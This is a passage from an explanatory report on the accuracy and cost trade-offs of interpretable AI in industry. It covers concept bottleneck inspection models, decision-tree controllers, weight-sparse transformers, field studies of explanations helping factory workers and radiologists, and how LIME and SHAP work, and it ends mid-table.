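Faults are rare, which makes it hard to tell which model is better. Suppose the test months contain 40 faults, of which the black box catches 36 and the EBM 34. Four of these faults are caught only by the black box, and two only by the EBM. If the two models were equally good, each of these six faults would be equally likely to be caught by either one, and a split at least as uneven as four to two would occur about 69% of the time. The plant would therefore have no good evidence that the black box was better, even though it caught more faults. To detect a real difference of this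 size, the plant would need several hundred faults, which may take years to collect or require records from many plants.

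## What does interpretability cost in vision, control and language models?

Sensor records suit interpretable models because each column already means something to an engineer. Images, control and language are harder. A photograph of a casting consists of millions of individually meaningless pixels. A controller's actions change the readings it must respond to next, and a language model must handle almost any sentence. To make these systems interpretable, designers must either build named parts into a neural network or replace the network.

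### Naming the defect first

A concept bottleneck model decides in two steps. Its first part, g, turns an image x into scores for features that people have named, such as "scratch" or "void". Its second part, f, sees only those scores:

decision = f(g(x))

If f is a weighted sum, an inspector can see how much the "scratch" score contributed to a rejection. She can't see how the model computed that score from the pixels, so the first part is still a black box. But if she looks at the casting and finds no scratch, she can correct the score and have the model recalculate its decision.

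Koh, Nguyen and colleagues tested the design on two tasks in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). In the first, the model identified 200 species of bird from 112 attributes such as wing colour. An ordinary network misidentified 17.5% of the photographs, and the best bottleneck model 19.9%. In the second, the model graded arthritis in knee x-rays on a four-level scale, using ten features that radiologists look for. The bottleneck model was slightly more accurate than the ordinary network on this task, with a typical error of 0.42 grades compared with 0.44. However, it used a small neural network to combine the features into a grade, so a radiologist could correct a feature but could not see how the features were combined.

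For industrial inspection, the best evidence comes from Stropeni, Zaccaria and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Visual Anomaly Detection via Concept Bottleneck Models*. Their detector, ConVAD, needs training images labelled with concepts. Factories don't have these, so the team used a vision-language model, which describes images in words, to propose concepts and label every image. For hazelnuts, the concepts included "hole" and "visible ink". On 400 images that people also labelled, the automatic labels were 91.3% accurate.

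The table shows results on MVTec AD, a standard set of inspection photographs. The score is the chance that a detector ranks a random defective item above a random good one.

| Detector | Real defects in training | Score |
|---|---|---|
| ConVAD | none | 0.81 |
| PatchCore, small network | none | 0.86 |
| Tiny-Dinomaly | none | 0.91 |
| AnomalyGPT | none | 0.97 |
| PatchCore, large network | none | 0.99 |
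| ConVAD | about 5 per product | 0.87 |
| ConVAD | all available | 0.96 |
| UNet | all available | 0.65 |

The fairest comparison is between ConVAD and the small PatchCore, since both use the same image network and neither was trained on real defects. ConVAD ranks 19% of pairs incorrectly and PatchCore 14%. ConVAD easily beats UNet when both are trained on real defects, but UNet is a weak baseline. The large PatchCore outperforms both without training on any defects.

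On two other inspection datasets, ConVAD's concept part scored 0.94 after training on real defects, slightly above the large PatchCore's 0.93 and 0.90, but PatchCore was again trained only on good items. A plant with plenty of labelled defects may therefore lose little by using named concepts, although a black box trained on the same defects might do better.

Most plants have few examples of defects to train a model on. ConVAD can train on artificial defects, which an image-editing model adds to photographs of good parts. For metal nuts, these looked too unlike real defects, and ConVAD scored only 0.66. Adding one real example of each type of defect raised the score to 0.84. Collecting a few real defects may be the cheapest way to recover some of the performance lost to interpretability here.

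ConVAD also has a second branch that looks for unfamiliar regions and can reject an item by itself. The concept branch determined about 88–91% of results. For the rest, an inspector would get a heat map but no named reason for the decision.

Once Stropeni and colleagues had corrected most of the concepts by hand, detection became nearly perfect for most product categories, but it got worse for transistors and toothbrushes, which have few concepts. In a factory, an inspector who had made that many corrections would already have inspected the part herself, so the result is little guide to how much labour a plant would save.

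ConVAD, the interpretable design, takes up 17.6 megabytes of memory, about half as much as the small PatchCore, while AnomalyGPT takes over 30 gigabytes. A plant with a modest computer beside each conveyor might choose ConVAD over AnomalyGPT for that reason alone.

More recent methods have also narrowed the accuracy gap on everyday photographs. *AnyBottle* (2026) reports a bottleneck model that finds concepts without manual labels. It matched the black box it learned from on most of six image datasets, came within two percentage points on two others, and did better on one set of flower photographs. Classifying flowers is a different task from detecting hairline cracks, so a factory would still have to run its own comparison.

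### When a named score carries something else

The scores in a bottleneck model can carry information that their names don't declare. Suppose a foundry's model has two concepts, "scratch" and "void", each scored from 0 to 1, and rejects a casting when

5 × scratch + 5 × void > 1.5

In the training images, castings from machine 3 all have a faint tooling mark and were defective more often than others. The network could learn to give unscratched castings a scratch score of 0.4 if they have the mark and 0.1 if they don't. With a threshold of 0.5, neither score counts as a scratch. But if there are no voids, the castings from machine 3 total 2.0 and are rejected, while the others total 0.5 and pass. The inspector sees "scratch" as the main reason for the rejection, although the tooling mark caused it.

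Researchers call this leakage. The way engineers train the model affects how easily it can happen. Koh and colleagues trained the two parts in different ways. In the independent version, the second part learned from the true yes-or-no labels. In the joint version, both parts learned together to minimise

error in the decision + λ × error in the concepts

where λ sets how much the concepts count. A small λ gives the network more freedom to adjust a concept score in whatever way helps the final decision. For the birds, λ was 0.01.

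The independent version misclassified 24.0% of the birds and the joint version 19.9%. The joint version's concepts were also slightly more accurate, so the difference doesn't prove that anything leaked. But that check counts only whether each yes-or-no concept is right, so it would miss the 0.4 and 0.1 in the foundry example. If the plant wants scores that reflect only the named concepts, the safer estimate of the accuracy lost on birds is the 6.5 percentage points between the ordinary network and the independent version, rather than the 2.4 points for the joint one.

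ConVAD is open to the same problem because it uses joint training and its final step takes in continuous scores. A buyer could test for it by rounding every concept score to yes or no before the final step and measuring how much accuracy falls. A large fall would be a warning, although some of the fall could come from losing legitimate detail, such as the difference between a faint scratch and a deep one. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) cites a 2024 method by Ragkousis and Parbhoo that uses decision trees to inspect and control leakage.

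### Comparing a part with stored examples

Prototype networks use pictures to explain their output. During training, the network selects a limited number of image patches as prototypes, such as a typical crack or undamaged edge. It then measures how closely each region of a new casting resembles each prototype and adds up the results. The inspector can compare a region with its matching prototype and judge whether they look alike. This suits defects that she recognises at once but can't put into words.

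As with KernelICL, the network's similarity measure is not interpretable, so two patches may count as similar because both show a crack or because both were lit from the left.

PatchCore works on a related principle. It stores internal descriptions of many patches from good items, and flags a new item if one of its patches is far from all of them. Its score of 0.99 suggests that comparing items with examples need not reduce accuracy. But PatchCore can store far more patches than anyone could look through. A prototype network must use a set small enough for people to check, which could reduce accuracy on products whose defects take many forms.

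### Turning a neural controller into a tree

Some control decisions are simple enough for a small decision tree. In the chiller data Luo and colleagues collected on mild days, two chillers used more energy than one when the building needed 200 tons of cooling, but less when it needed 800 tons. A tree with one split on the cooling load could make that choice, and any operator could check it.

Larger trees are harder to learn directly, so researchers often train a neural network first and then fit a tree to imitate it. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018) introduced the best-known method, VIPER, which is unrelated to the Salem diagnostic program of the same name. As *MAVIPER* (2022) describes it, the current tree runs the system for a while, and the neural network labels every situation that arises with the action it would have taken. The algorithm adds these examples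 to its training data, fits a new tree, and repeats. It keeps the best of these trees at the end.

Letting the tree run the system matters because its mistakes lead to situations the network would have avoided. If the tree learned only from the network's record, it would have no examples of how to recover from them.

The algorithm also gives more weight to situations where a wrong action would be costly:

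weight = V(s) − lowest Q(s, a)

V(s) is the network's expected total reward from situation s, and Q(s, a) is the expected total if it takes action a first. Suppose the reward is the energy saved. If the worst action would waste 1 kWh in one situation and 50 kWh in another, the second gets 50 times the weight, so training a small tree prioritizes choosing the right action there.

VIPER's trees may still have too many nodes for a person to work through, as *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues. VIPER also needs a fixed list of actions. A valve can take any position, so an engineer would have to divide its range into steps. With ten steps for each of the 12 settings in the chiller trial, the controller would have a trillion combinations to choose from.

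Later work gives engineers more control over the size of the tree. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) compares trees of 4 to 128 nodes with linear rules and very small networks. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) starts with a large tree and cuts it back in stages, testing the performance of each version. An engineer can see which branch each stage removed and stop before the controller gets noticeably worse. The 2025 comparison used Atari games, simulated walking robots and textbook exercises such as balancing a pole, so its results can't be used to estimate how much steam a readable controller would waste in a chemical plant.

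Interpretable controllers may perform worse partly because they are fitted to imitate a black box. *Interpretable Policies for Reinforcement Learning by Genetic Programming* (Hein, Udluft and Runkler, 2017) instead uses genetic programming to search for short formulas that control a system well. The method starts with random formulas, keeps the best, and combines and alters them over many generations. It judges each formula by how well it controls a model of the system learned from past records. On three simulated tasks, including one designed to resemble industrial control, these formulas did better than formulas fitted to imitate a good black-box controller.

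A likely reason is that imitation scores a formula on how closely it matches the controller's outputs, not on how well it runs the plant. A formula might match the controller's valve positions to within 1% almost all the time and still differ in the few minutes when the column is about to flood. Hein and colleagues compared two kinds of readable controller, so their result shows that the method matters, but it doesn't show how much reward a plant loses by not using a black box.

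### Learned controllers at work

Google first used AI to recommend cooling settings for its data centres, then let it control the cooling directly. In the first stage, managers could accept or refuse the recommendations, and the system cut the energy used for cooling by about 40%, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018). Operators found the recommendations took too much effort to carry out, and Google then let the system act on its own. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reported average savings of about 30% in this second stage, up from 12% at its launch nine months earlier.

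Gamble and Gao say that they gave up some energy savings by restricting the system to a narrower range of operation. The difference between 40% and 30% doesn't measure how much was given up for safety, because the two figures come from different periods and the second was still improving. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that critics faulted the 40% claim for lacking peer review and reproducibility. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* doesn't count Google's system as confirmed reinforcement learning.

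The system discards actions whose effects it predicts with low confidence. Google checks each remaining action against a list of limits that operators wrote, then again in the data centre's own control system. If the controller breaks a limit, the system automatically switches to a neutral state, and operators can return to the old rules at any time. Operators could also learn by watching it. One was surprised to see it use winter weather to make colder water than normal, which reduced the energy needed for cooling.

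The trial by Luo and colleagues gives stronger evidence because the learned controller and the old rules ran the same chillers on alternate days for three months at each site. The comparison covered only hours with similar weather and cooling load, and excluded the first two hours after each handover. The controller had to stay within 59 limits on its actions and 24 on the resulting conditions. It could guarantee only the limits on its actions, and it met the others about as often as the old rules did.

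Those old rules are also readable, so their energy use is an upper limit on what an interpretable controller would need at these two sites. The neural networks' savings of 9% and 13% mean that the rules used about 10% and 15% more energy than the networks. A readable controller learned from data could hardly do worse, since the owner could always keep the rules. It might do much better, because people could understand some of what the networks had found. For example, an engineer could add a rule to run the cooling towers harder and produce colder water, as the networks did, which saved more energy in the chillers than it used in the towers.

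The team tested the networks like ordinary software, changing one setting at a time, such as raising the chilled water target by half a degree, and comparing the predicted change in energy use with what experts expected. The tests showed that networks trained on the historical records could predict energy use well without taking the settings into account, because the old rules had rarely varied them. Such a network is useless for choosing between settings, but its low prediction error hides this.

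Earlier attempts at conventional automatic control had failed at the Yokkaichi distillation column. Yokogawa (2022) describes the checks before the new controller's first autonomous run, which lasted 35 days. The team compared the controller's behaviour with past operating data, including what it would have done during past problems, and asked veteran operators whether they were satisfied with its instructions. The plant kept its existing interlocks, which block unsafe operations. The controller holds the liquid level within 5% of its target, and operators can switch back to normal control.

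During those 35 days, operators phoned a manager several times to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways they hadn't thought of. Staff interviewed in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* say operators are now comfortable with the AI and learn new techniques by watching it. The operators' confidence seems to come from experience. Yokogawa lists "explainable operation" among the benefits of its method but doesn't describe any explanation given to operators.

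The reported 40% cut in steam at Yokkaichi comes from the companies that built and bought the controller. Their accounts also differ on a point that matters for reliability. Yokogawa announced in 2023 that the same control model could stay in use after a maintenance shutdown, but its later customer story describes a new, more stable version that went into use after the 2022 shutdown.

In a newer installation at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant, several learned controllers run the unit that removes acid gases. Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (2025) reports initial results: the unit used 10–15% less steam and amine (the liquid that absorbs the gases) and about 5% less electricity, though the detailed evaluation was still under way. As in Japan, Yokogawa trained the controllers on a simulator and relied on the plant's existing safety functions.

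### Language models with most of their connections removed

A plant might use a language model to search its manuals, draft work orders or decide which tool another program should run. These models are usually transformers, neural networks whose billions of weights determine how strongly one internal signal affects another. Almost every signal affects many others, so it is very hard to trace what caused a particular answer.

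In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make the tracing easier by removing most of the connections. They trained small transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

They then gave the models 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, such as choosing a single or a double quotation mark to end a piece of text. For each task, they deleted as much of the network as they could while it still did the task well, and called what remained a circuit. At the same general level of skill, the circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary ones.

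The circuit for quotation marks has only 12 nodes and 9 connections. One early signal detects a quotation mark, and another records whether it is single or double. A later step finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text. The model could still do the task when the researchers deleted everything else, but it did badly when they deleted only the circuit.

Engineers can also use a readable circuit to predict a model's mistakes. One model calculated how many brackets to close by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the whole text. The researchers reasoned that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability failed in the same way. An engineer who knew that an industrial plant's AI assistant had this weakness could warn users about long inputs before anyone had an accident.

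Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computing to train and use than ordinary models of similar ability. A plant that pays $1,000 a month in computing for an ordinary assistant would pay at least $100,000 for an equally able sparse one. If the total number of weights is fixed, setting more of them to zero makes a model easier to read but less capable. A larger model with the same number of non-zero weights is both easier to read and more capable, but Gao and colleagues could not keep the models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Each of the three circuits they studied closely took a researcher about a day, and they describe parts of the more complex ones as only partly understood.

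*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends this work by trying to explain single weights. It finds that many non-zero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models. The largest model named in its tests, an ordinary one used for comparison, has only about 70 million weights. Because one weight can play different roles in different circuits, a technician could not tell from a list of explained weights alone why the assistant recommended closing a valve.

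### Which costs could better methods remove?

For controllers, much of the performance lost to interpretability is probably due to immature methods. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that VIPER's trees don't achieve the best possible balance of size and performance, so some of their loss is due to the algorithm. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) similarly says that neural networks often outperform simpler models because they are easier to train well, not because simpler models can't represent a good solution. Plant operators have also left obvious alternatives untried. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization* points out that classical optimisation, whose calculations anyone can check, suits the smooth physics of cooling but is missing from research on data centres.

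Better methods won't make every controller short enough to read. A plant with 83 limits, some of which depend on the weather and on each other, needs a complicated controller whoever writes it. One limit in the chiller trial was a formula with several nested minimums and maximums.

In inspection, part of the accuracy gap comes from a shortage of real defects, which a plant can reduce by collecting examples. Another part is inherent to the task, because inspectors can see features they can't name. A foundry could estimate this second part before buying anything by asking two inspectors to sort castings using only an agreed list of named features. If they do much worse than when they judge freely, a concept bottleneck with the same list will probably lose accuracy too, unless information beyond the named features leaks through it.

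Language models are the hardest case. Gao and colleagues expect better training and software to recover some of the lost efficiency, but they attribute the rest to fundamental constraints and think sparse networks are unlikely ever to be as efficient as ordinary ones. They also acknowledge that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that can't be described simply. A plant can sometimes avoid these problems by giving the system a narrower job. If it only has to send fault reports to one of six maintenance teams, an additive model that counts words may be accurate enough, and a supervisor can read all of its weights.

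## Do explanations help operators and engineers do better work?

Supporters of explainability often claim that it makes a plant more efficient. If explanations help staff trace defects or catch a system's mistakes, the gains could outweigh a small loss of accuracy. The claim covers two different kinds of work. A process engineer may spend months looking for something to change in a plant and can test an idea before adopting it, while an inspector beside a conveyor has a few seconds to accept or overrule each output.

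### Tracing defects in a chip factory

In *Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence to Improve Process Quality*, Senoner, Netland and Feuerriegel (2022) looked for the causes of defective transistor chips at a Hitachi ABB factory in Switzerland. The chips start as thin slices of silicon, which go through 200 processes in batches. Staff test the chips only at the end, so they can't tell from a failed chip which process damaged it. The factory had records of 1,197 batches with 3,614 measurements each, but only one measurement had a correlation above 0.25 with the yield, the share of chips that pass.

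The team trained a boosted-tree model, a black box, to predict each batch's yield. They then used SHAP to divide each prediction among the measurements, so that every measurement had a value for the points it added to or took from the predicted yield. To rank the processes, they calculated

importance of a process = sum of the average sizes of its measurements' SHAP values

The size of a value ignores its sign. If a measurement adds 3 points to half of the predictions and takes 3 points from the rest, its average effect is zero but its average size is 3, so the engineers can see that it matters. A process that implants impurities in the silicon stood out with an importance of 4.18, as did one that etches the wafers, with 2.30. The importance was below 0.1 for 159 of the 200 processes.

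The engineers couldn't adjust the measurements in these two processes directly, but they suspected that the readings depended on which machine had done the work. So the team averaged the SHAP values for each machine, and the factory tested the best and worst machines on a new batch. It split 24 wafers into four groups of six and treated them identically in every other process. The company reported yields on a scale where 0 is the worst batch in the records and 100 is the best, to keep the true figures secret.

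| Implantation machine | Etching machine | Scaled yield |
|---|---|---|
| worst | worst | 38.2 |
| best | worst | 50.6 |
| worst | best | 85.7 |
| best | best | 86.0 |

The factory's experts then suggested physical causes. The poorly performing implantation machines were prone to stray particles, and one type of etching machine scratched the wafers while loading them.

Hitachi ABB calculated that the two changes cut yield loss by 21.7% compared with the average batch in its records. That figure comes from comparing six wafers that scored 86.0 with a historical average of 82.1. Yields in the records had a standard deviation of 12.3 between batches, so an ordinary batch could easily score 4 points above average. The comparison within the new batch is much better evidence that the machines matter, but it exaggerates what the factory stood to gain, because most wafers had not been going through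 the two worst machines.

Hitachi ABB later used the method on another product, and yield loss fell by 51.3% in a before-and-after comparison of February to June 2020 with July to August 2020. The company had picked the product because its yield was low, and unusually low yields often recover somewhat by themselves. Other changes that summer may also have helped.

Neither result isolates the effect of the explanations, because the experiment compared machines, not engineers with and without SHAP. Engineers with the same records might have found the bad etching machines by comparing average yields machine by machine, though some evidence suggests they would have missed them. The company had not identified the processes behind the second product's losses using its usual tools of correlations and expert knowledge. On the first product, a linear model picked out only the measurement already strongly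 correlated with yield and gave the etching process no weight. A nonlinear model therefore seems to have been useful, and the explanations let engineers act on what it had learned. A readable nonlinear model, such as an EBM, might have done the same job.

The engineers also did not need to trust the explanations. If SHAP had pointed to the wrong machine, the four groups would have had similar yields and the factory would have lost only some time and a few wafers.

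### Inspecting circuit boards with a heatmap

An inspector can't run an experiment on every circuit board. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser et al., 2024), the same three researchers and two colleagues tested explanations in this kind of work at a Siemens factory in Zug. They asked 48 factory workers to approve or reject 200 images of circuit boards, 28 of which had defects. Every worker saw the board, a reference image of a faultless one, and an AI-generated quality score from 0 to 100. One randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap of where the board seemed to differ from a faultless one.

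The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of good boards approved and the share of defective boards rejected. Workers with only the score averaged 88.6%, while those with the heatmap averaged 96.3%. The heatmap group caught 93.0% of the defects, compared with 82.0% for the score-only group. Both groups took about five seconds per image.

The system would have achieved 95.6% by itself. The workers who saw only its score did worse than that, which fits Buijsman's argument that an accurate system doesn't guarantee accurate decisions. The published rates imply that the system made five mistakes on the 200 images: two missed defects and three false alarms. The average worker made about 13 mistakes with the score alone and about 3 with the heatmap.

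Nearly all of the improvement came from workers overruling fewer correct outputs. Workers with only the score overruled about 13 of the 195 correct outputs, and those with the heatmap overruled about 3. Both groups corrected most of the system's five mistakes. The rate was 86.4% with only the score and 96.9% with the heatmap, a difference of about half a board per worker.

This is the best evidence that explanations can help operators, because the researchers assigned real workers at random and gave them a copy of their normal task. But it comes from a single shift at one factory, and 14% of the boards were defective. On a normal day almost every board is good, so workers might look at the heatmaps less carefully.

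It is also unclear how much the workers' expertise contributed. Senoner and colleagues expected experts to benefit by comparing the explanation with what they know about the product. But when the researchers repeated the task with untrained people recruited online, the heatmap raised balanced accuracy by 6.3 percentage points, nearly as much as the 7.7 points for factory workers. The main benefit may have been knowing where to look, which a heatmap can provide whether or not it shows what the network responded to.

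### Better judgement or more agreement?

The same team gave 113 American radiologists 50 chest x-rays to check for lung lesions. Heatmaps again raised balanced accuracy, from 79.1% to 83.8%, but the radiologists used them differently from the factory workers.

| Group | Followed correct outputs | Followed wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Factory workers, score only | 93.5% | 13.6% |
| Factory workers, heatmap | 98.6% | 3.1% |
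| Radiologists, score only | 72.4% | 42.3% |
| Radiologists, heatmap | 82.1% | 49.2% |

With heatmaps, the factory workers followed more of the correct outputs and fewer of the wrong ones. The radiologists followed more of both, but they still did better overall because the system was right about 45 of the 50 x-rays. The increase in wrong outputs they followed is uncertain because it is based on only the other five x-rays.

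The general relationship for a yes-or-no decision is

accuracy = q × c + (1 − q) × (1 − w)

where q is the system's accuracy, c is the share of its correct outputs that the person follows, and w is the share of its wrong outputs that she follows. Suppose the system is right 90% of the time, and an inspector follows 80% of its correct outputs and 40% of its wrong ones. Her accuracy is 0.72 + 0.06 = 78%. If an explanation makes her more trusting in general, so that she follows 95% and 55%, her accuracy rises to 90%. If instead it helps her recognise mistakes, so that she follows 95% and 10%, it rises to 94.5%.

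Persuasion alone can therefore help someone who distrusts a good system, but the benefit is limited. If she follows every output, her accuracy is exactly q, and the plant could get the same result without her. To beat the system consistently, she has to tell its right outputs from its wrong ones, and an explanation helps her do that only if a wrong output looks wrong once she sees the explanation.

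Checking was probably easier at Siemens. If the heatmap marks a component that looks the same in the reference image, the worker can conclude that the alarm is false. A radiologist has no image of the same lungs without the lesion, so a marked shadow may remain ambiguous. In maze experiments that Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues published in 2023, explanations reduced overreliance, the habit of accepting wrong outputs, mainly when the maze was hard to solve but the explanation made the answer easy to check.

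### Experiments with little benefit, or harm

Many other experiments have found less benefit than the one at Siemens. A 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone covered 106 experiments in which people worked with AI. On average, the person and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to help when the person was better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better. Giving people explanations made no significant difference.

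That is a stricter test than comparing people who have explanations with people who don't. The Siemens workers with heatmaps narrowly passed it, scoring 96.3% against the system's 95.6%. The average doesn't rule out a benefit from a well-designed inspection screen, because it covers both explanations that were easy to check and ones that weren't, but a plant shouldn't assume there will be one.

Interpretable models have the same problem. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked participants to estimate the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple linear model. Some participants saw how the model weighted each input, while others saw only its estimate. Those who saw the weights of a model with two inputs were best at predicting its estimates, but they followed it no more closely when doing so would have helped.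 Participants who could see the model's workings were worse at noticing and correcting its large errors on unusual apartments, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

The participants were not property experts, and they had little time with each apartment. An engineer who studies an EBM's curves for a week before approving it is in a much better position. The result is a reason for caution about showing those curves to an operator during an alarm, when the most useful information may be that today's readings are unlike anything in the training data.

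Explanations can also fail when the system is badly wrong. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) asked hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute breathing problems. When the system was working normally, heatmaps improved accuracy by 1.5 percentage points over the AI's output alone. With a deliberately biased system, the clinicians' accuracy was about 11 points lower than when they worked unaided. Adding heatmaps recovered only about 2 of these points, which could have been chance, even though some heatmaps highlighted parts of the x-ray unrelated to the diagnosis. Senoner and colleagues suggest that seeing the biased system may have made the clinicians trust the normal one less, which would have reduced the benefit of its heatmaps. The result is still worth considering, because an operator may also see good and bad outputs from the same system.

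Fluent explanations from language models create a further risk. In a 2025 experiment with 308 participants, Sunnie Kim and colleagues found that explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, whether right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the model also gave sources, or when its explanation contradicted itself. A technician who asks an assistant for a valve's pressure limit would therefore be safer with a link to the relevant page of the manual than with a persuasive explanation.

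### When checking uses up the savings

Explanations might speed up decisions even if they don't improve them. In *Explainability as a Compliance Requirement*, Shah, Hussein and colleagues (2025) interviewed ten engineers in regulated industries, including aerospace, cars, medical devices and energy. The engineers had all used AI tools that turn written requirements into design diagrams, such as a chart of the messages between a car's brakes and its central controller. Seven still used such tools, and three had stopped.

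The tools produced a draft in minutes, but the engineers then had to check it against the requirements line by line. One team planned two weeks for the design phase of a telecommunications project and needed almost six because of the checking. An engineer in industrial automation said his team spent longer verifying the diagrams than it would have spent drawing them. Another team didn't show the output to outside stakeholders, because it couldn't explain how the tool had arrived at it.

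The checks were necessary. One tool left out interactions between the braking system and the controller. Another assumed a default waiting time before a medical device passed on an alert. A third tool, used in the energy sector, treated a load balancer in a power grid as the network component of the same name.

Shah and colleagues blame the delays on the lack of explanations, but the tools in these examples also made errors. A more accurate tool that explained nothing would have needed fewer corrections, although a regulated company would still have to check it. The interviews can't separate the two causes, because the ten engineers, recruited through LinkedIn, described their own experience, and nobody timed the same task with and without explanations. The engineers also worked on designs, so their experience may not apply in a control room.

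The engineers most wanted a link from each part of a diagram to the requirement behind it. One thought this could save days or even weeks. Such links would help engineers find parts that the tool had added or misunderstood more quickly, because they could go straight to the sentence it had used. The links wouldn't reveal omissions, since a missing interaction would have no link, so the tool would also have to list every requirement that it had not linked to any part of the diagram. Some of the engineers already compared the requirements with the diagram by hand. These links explain little about how a language model works internally, but engineers can check them against a document they already have.

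The same reasoning applies to a fault detector. If an alarm comes with the stretch of vibration data that triggered it, a technician can look at that stretch first. If it comes only with a probability of 0.87, the technician has to search the whole record and may decide that inspecting the machine is faster.

### What can an operator do with a feature score?

LIME and SHAP usually present their results as feature scores, which show how much each input contributed to an output. *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0* (Pereira, Ferreira and Paulo, 2026), a survey of systems that monitor and adapt to workers, concludes that data scientists can interpret these scores but factory operators can rarely act on them. This conclusion draws on an earlier review of explanation methods in manufacturing, and neither claim comes with a count of how often operators succeed.

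Their example is a system that predicts fatigue from wearable sensors. Other researchers tested it on 43 manufacturing workers. SHAP showed that chest movement and maximum heart rate were among the strongest predictors. A dashboard displayed the workers' vital signs and a continuous fatigue score. But a supervisor who sees a high score and a list of sensors still doesn't know whether to move someone to another station, slow the line or call a break.

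Pereira and colleagues would replace "variable X1 drives fatigue" with an instruction to change the height of the workbench so that the worker reaches overhead less. The instruction is easier to act on, and it is easier to check because it includes a reason that anyone at the bench can confirm by watching. Without the reason, the worker could only obey or ignore the instruction, like the supervisors at the car factory who received recommendations without explanations.

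Using SHAP scores to tell workers what to change requires a further inference, which could be wrong. The scores may correctly show that chest movement raises the predicted fatigue, but a worker may move differently because he is tired, in which case moving less would not reduce his fatigue. An ergonomist has to establish which changes help before the dashboard can recommend them. CNH's operators and maintenance engineers needed different explanations of the same machine errors, and a fatigue system would likewise need separate displays for the worker and the ergonomist.

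### Explanations that teach experts something

Bobek, Nowaczyk and colleagues (2023) argue in *Why Industry 5.0 Needs XAI 2.0?* that most explanation methods for industry have the wrong aim, which is to help developers debug models. Often the more basic problem is that nobody fully understands a plant's data. Companies install sensors first and only later ask what the readings mean, so the records are noisy, incomplete and mostly unlabelled. A model that predicts well from such records may have learned something about the process that the plant's experts don't know, and Bobek and colleagues want to use explanations to extract it.

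They ask for four changes. Explanations should add knowledge instead of confirming what experts already believe. Experts should be able to tell the system what they need explained and in how much detail. They should also be able to check an explanation against established knowledge and dispute it. The result should be usable in the plant or in its next model.

Their cases come from a European project on predictive maintenance. For metro trains, some rule-based methods could already show which sensor or module was behaving abnormally, but not the root cause. With an imprecise explanation, the maintenance team could go to the wrong part and leave the faulty one in service. In steelmaking, engineers could check whether an explanation is plausible against the well-understood physics, but existing methods made little use of that knowledge. For wind farms, they object that LIME can give quite different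 explanations for nearly identical readings, which would confuse a maintenance planner.

Bobek and colleagues argue briefly from experience and do not measure whether plants that follow their advice do better. The best support for their view so far comes from the chip factory, where the explanation led experts to an etching process that a linear model had missed. The experts could then connect the losses to scratches on the wafers.

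However, an explanation that offers new knowledge can conflict with what experts already know. Either the engineers or the model may then be wrong, and checking the explanation against existing knowledge would favour the engineers every time. Hitachi ABB settled the question with a test on 24 wafers. A steelworks could try a disputed furnace setting on a few batches before changing its procedures. Operators who have to decide within seconds whether to stop a line can't run such a test, so any new knowledge has to reach them afterwards, as a tested rule, a better alarm or a repaired machine.

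## How do post-hoc explanations work, and how faithful are they?

Unlike Hitachi ABB, people who have to accept or contest a decision usually can't test the explanation first, so they need it to be faithful to the model. The common post-hoc methods for industrial models are LIME, SHAP, heatmaps and counterfactual explanations. All of them can mislead even when nobody intends them to.

### How LIME and SHAP work

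LIME explains one output by fitting a simple model to the black box's behaviour around it. Suppose a black box gives a pump a 70% risk of failure. The program then takes these steps:

1. It makes perhaps 1,000 altered copies of the pump's readings, some with a lower temperature, some with more vibration, and so on.
2. It runs the black box on every copy.
3. It gives more weight to the copies that are closest to the real readings.
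4. It fits a simple model to the results, usually a weighted sum of the readings, and reports the weights.

A weight of 0.02 per degree means that, near this pump's readings, the black box's predicted risk rises by about two percentage points for each extra degree. The weights depend on how much the copies differ from the original. Because the copies are random, a second run can give somewhat different weights.

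SHAP divides the difference between an output and a baseline among the inputs. It uses a formula that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for sharing a team's winnings among its players:

φj = sum over S of [ |S|! × (p − |S| − 1)! / p! ] × [ v(S with j) − v(S) ]

φj is the score of input j, p is the number of inputs, and S is each group of inputs that leaves out j, taken in turn. The term v(S) is the model's average output when the inputs in S have this pump's values and the others have values from the baseline records. The second bracket is the change in that average when j joins the group. The first bracket is the share of all joining orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before j, so the score is the average change over all orders.

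For a model with 50 sensor values, the sum for each input has more than 500 trillion terms. Programs therefore estimate it from a sample of groups or use shortcuts for certain models, such as decision trees.

### One explanation, two different models

The table shows the risk of failure that two invented models give a machine.

| Vibration | Temperature | Black box | Additive model |
|---|---|---|---|
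| normal | normal | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| high | normal | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| normal | high | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| high | high | 0.70 | 0.70 |

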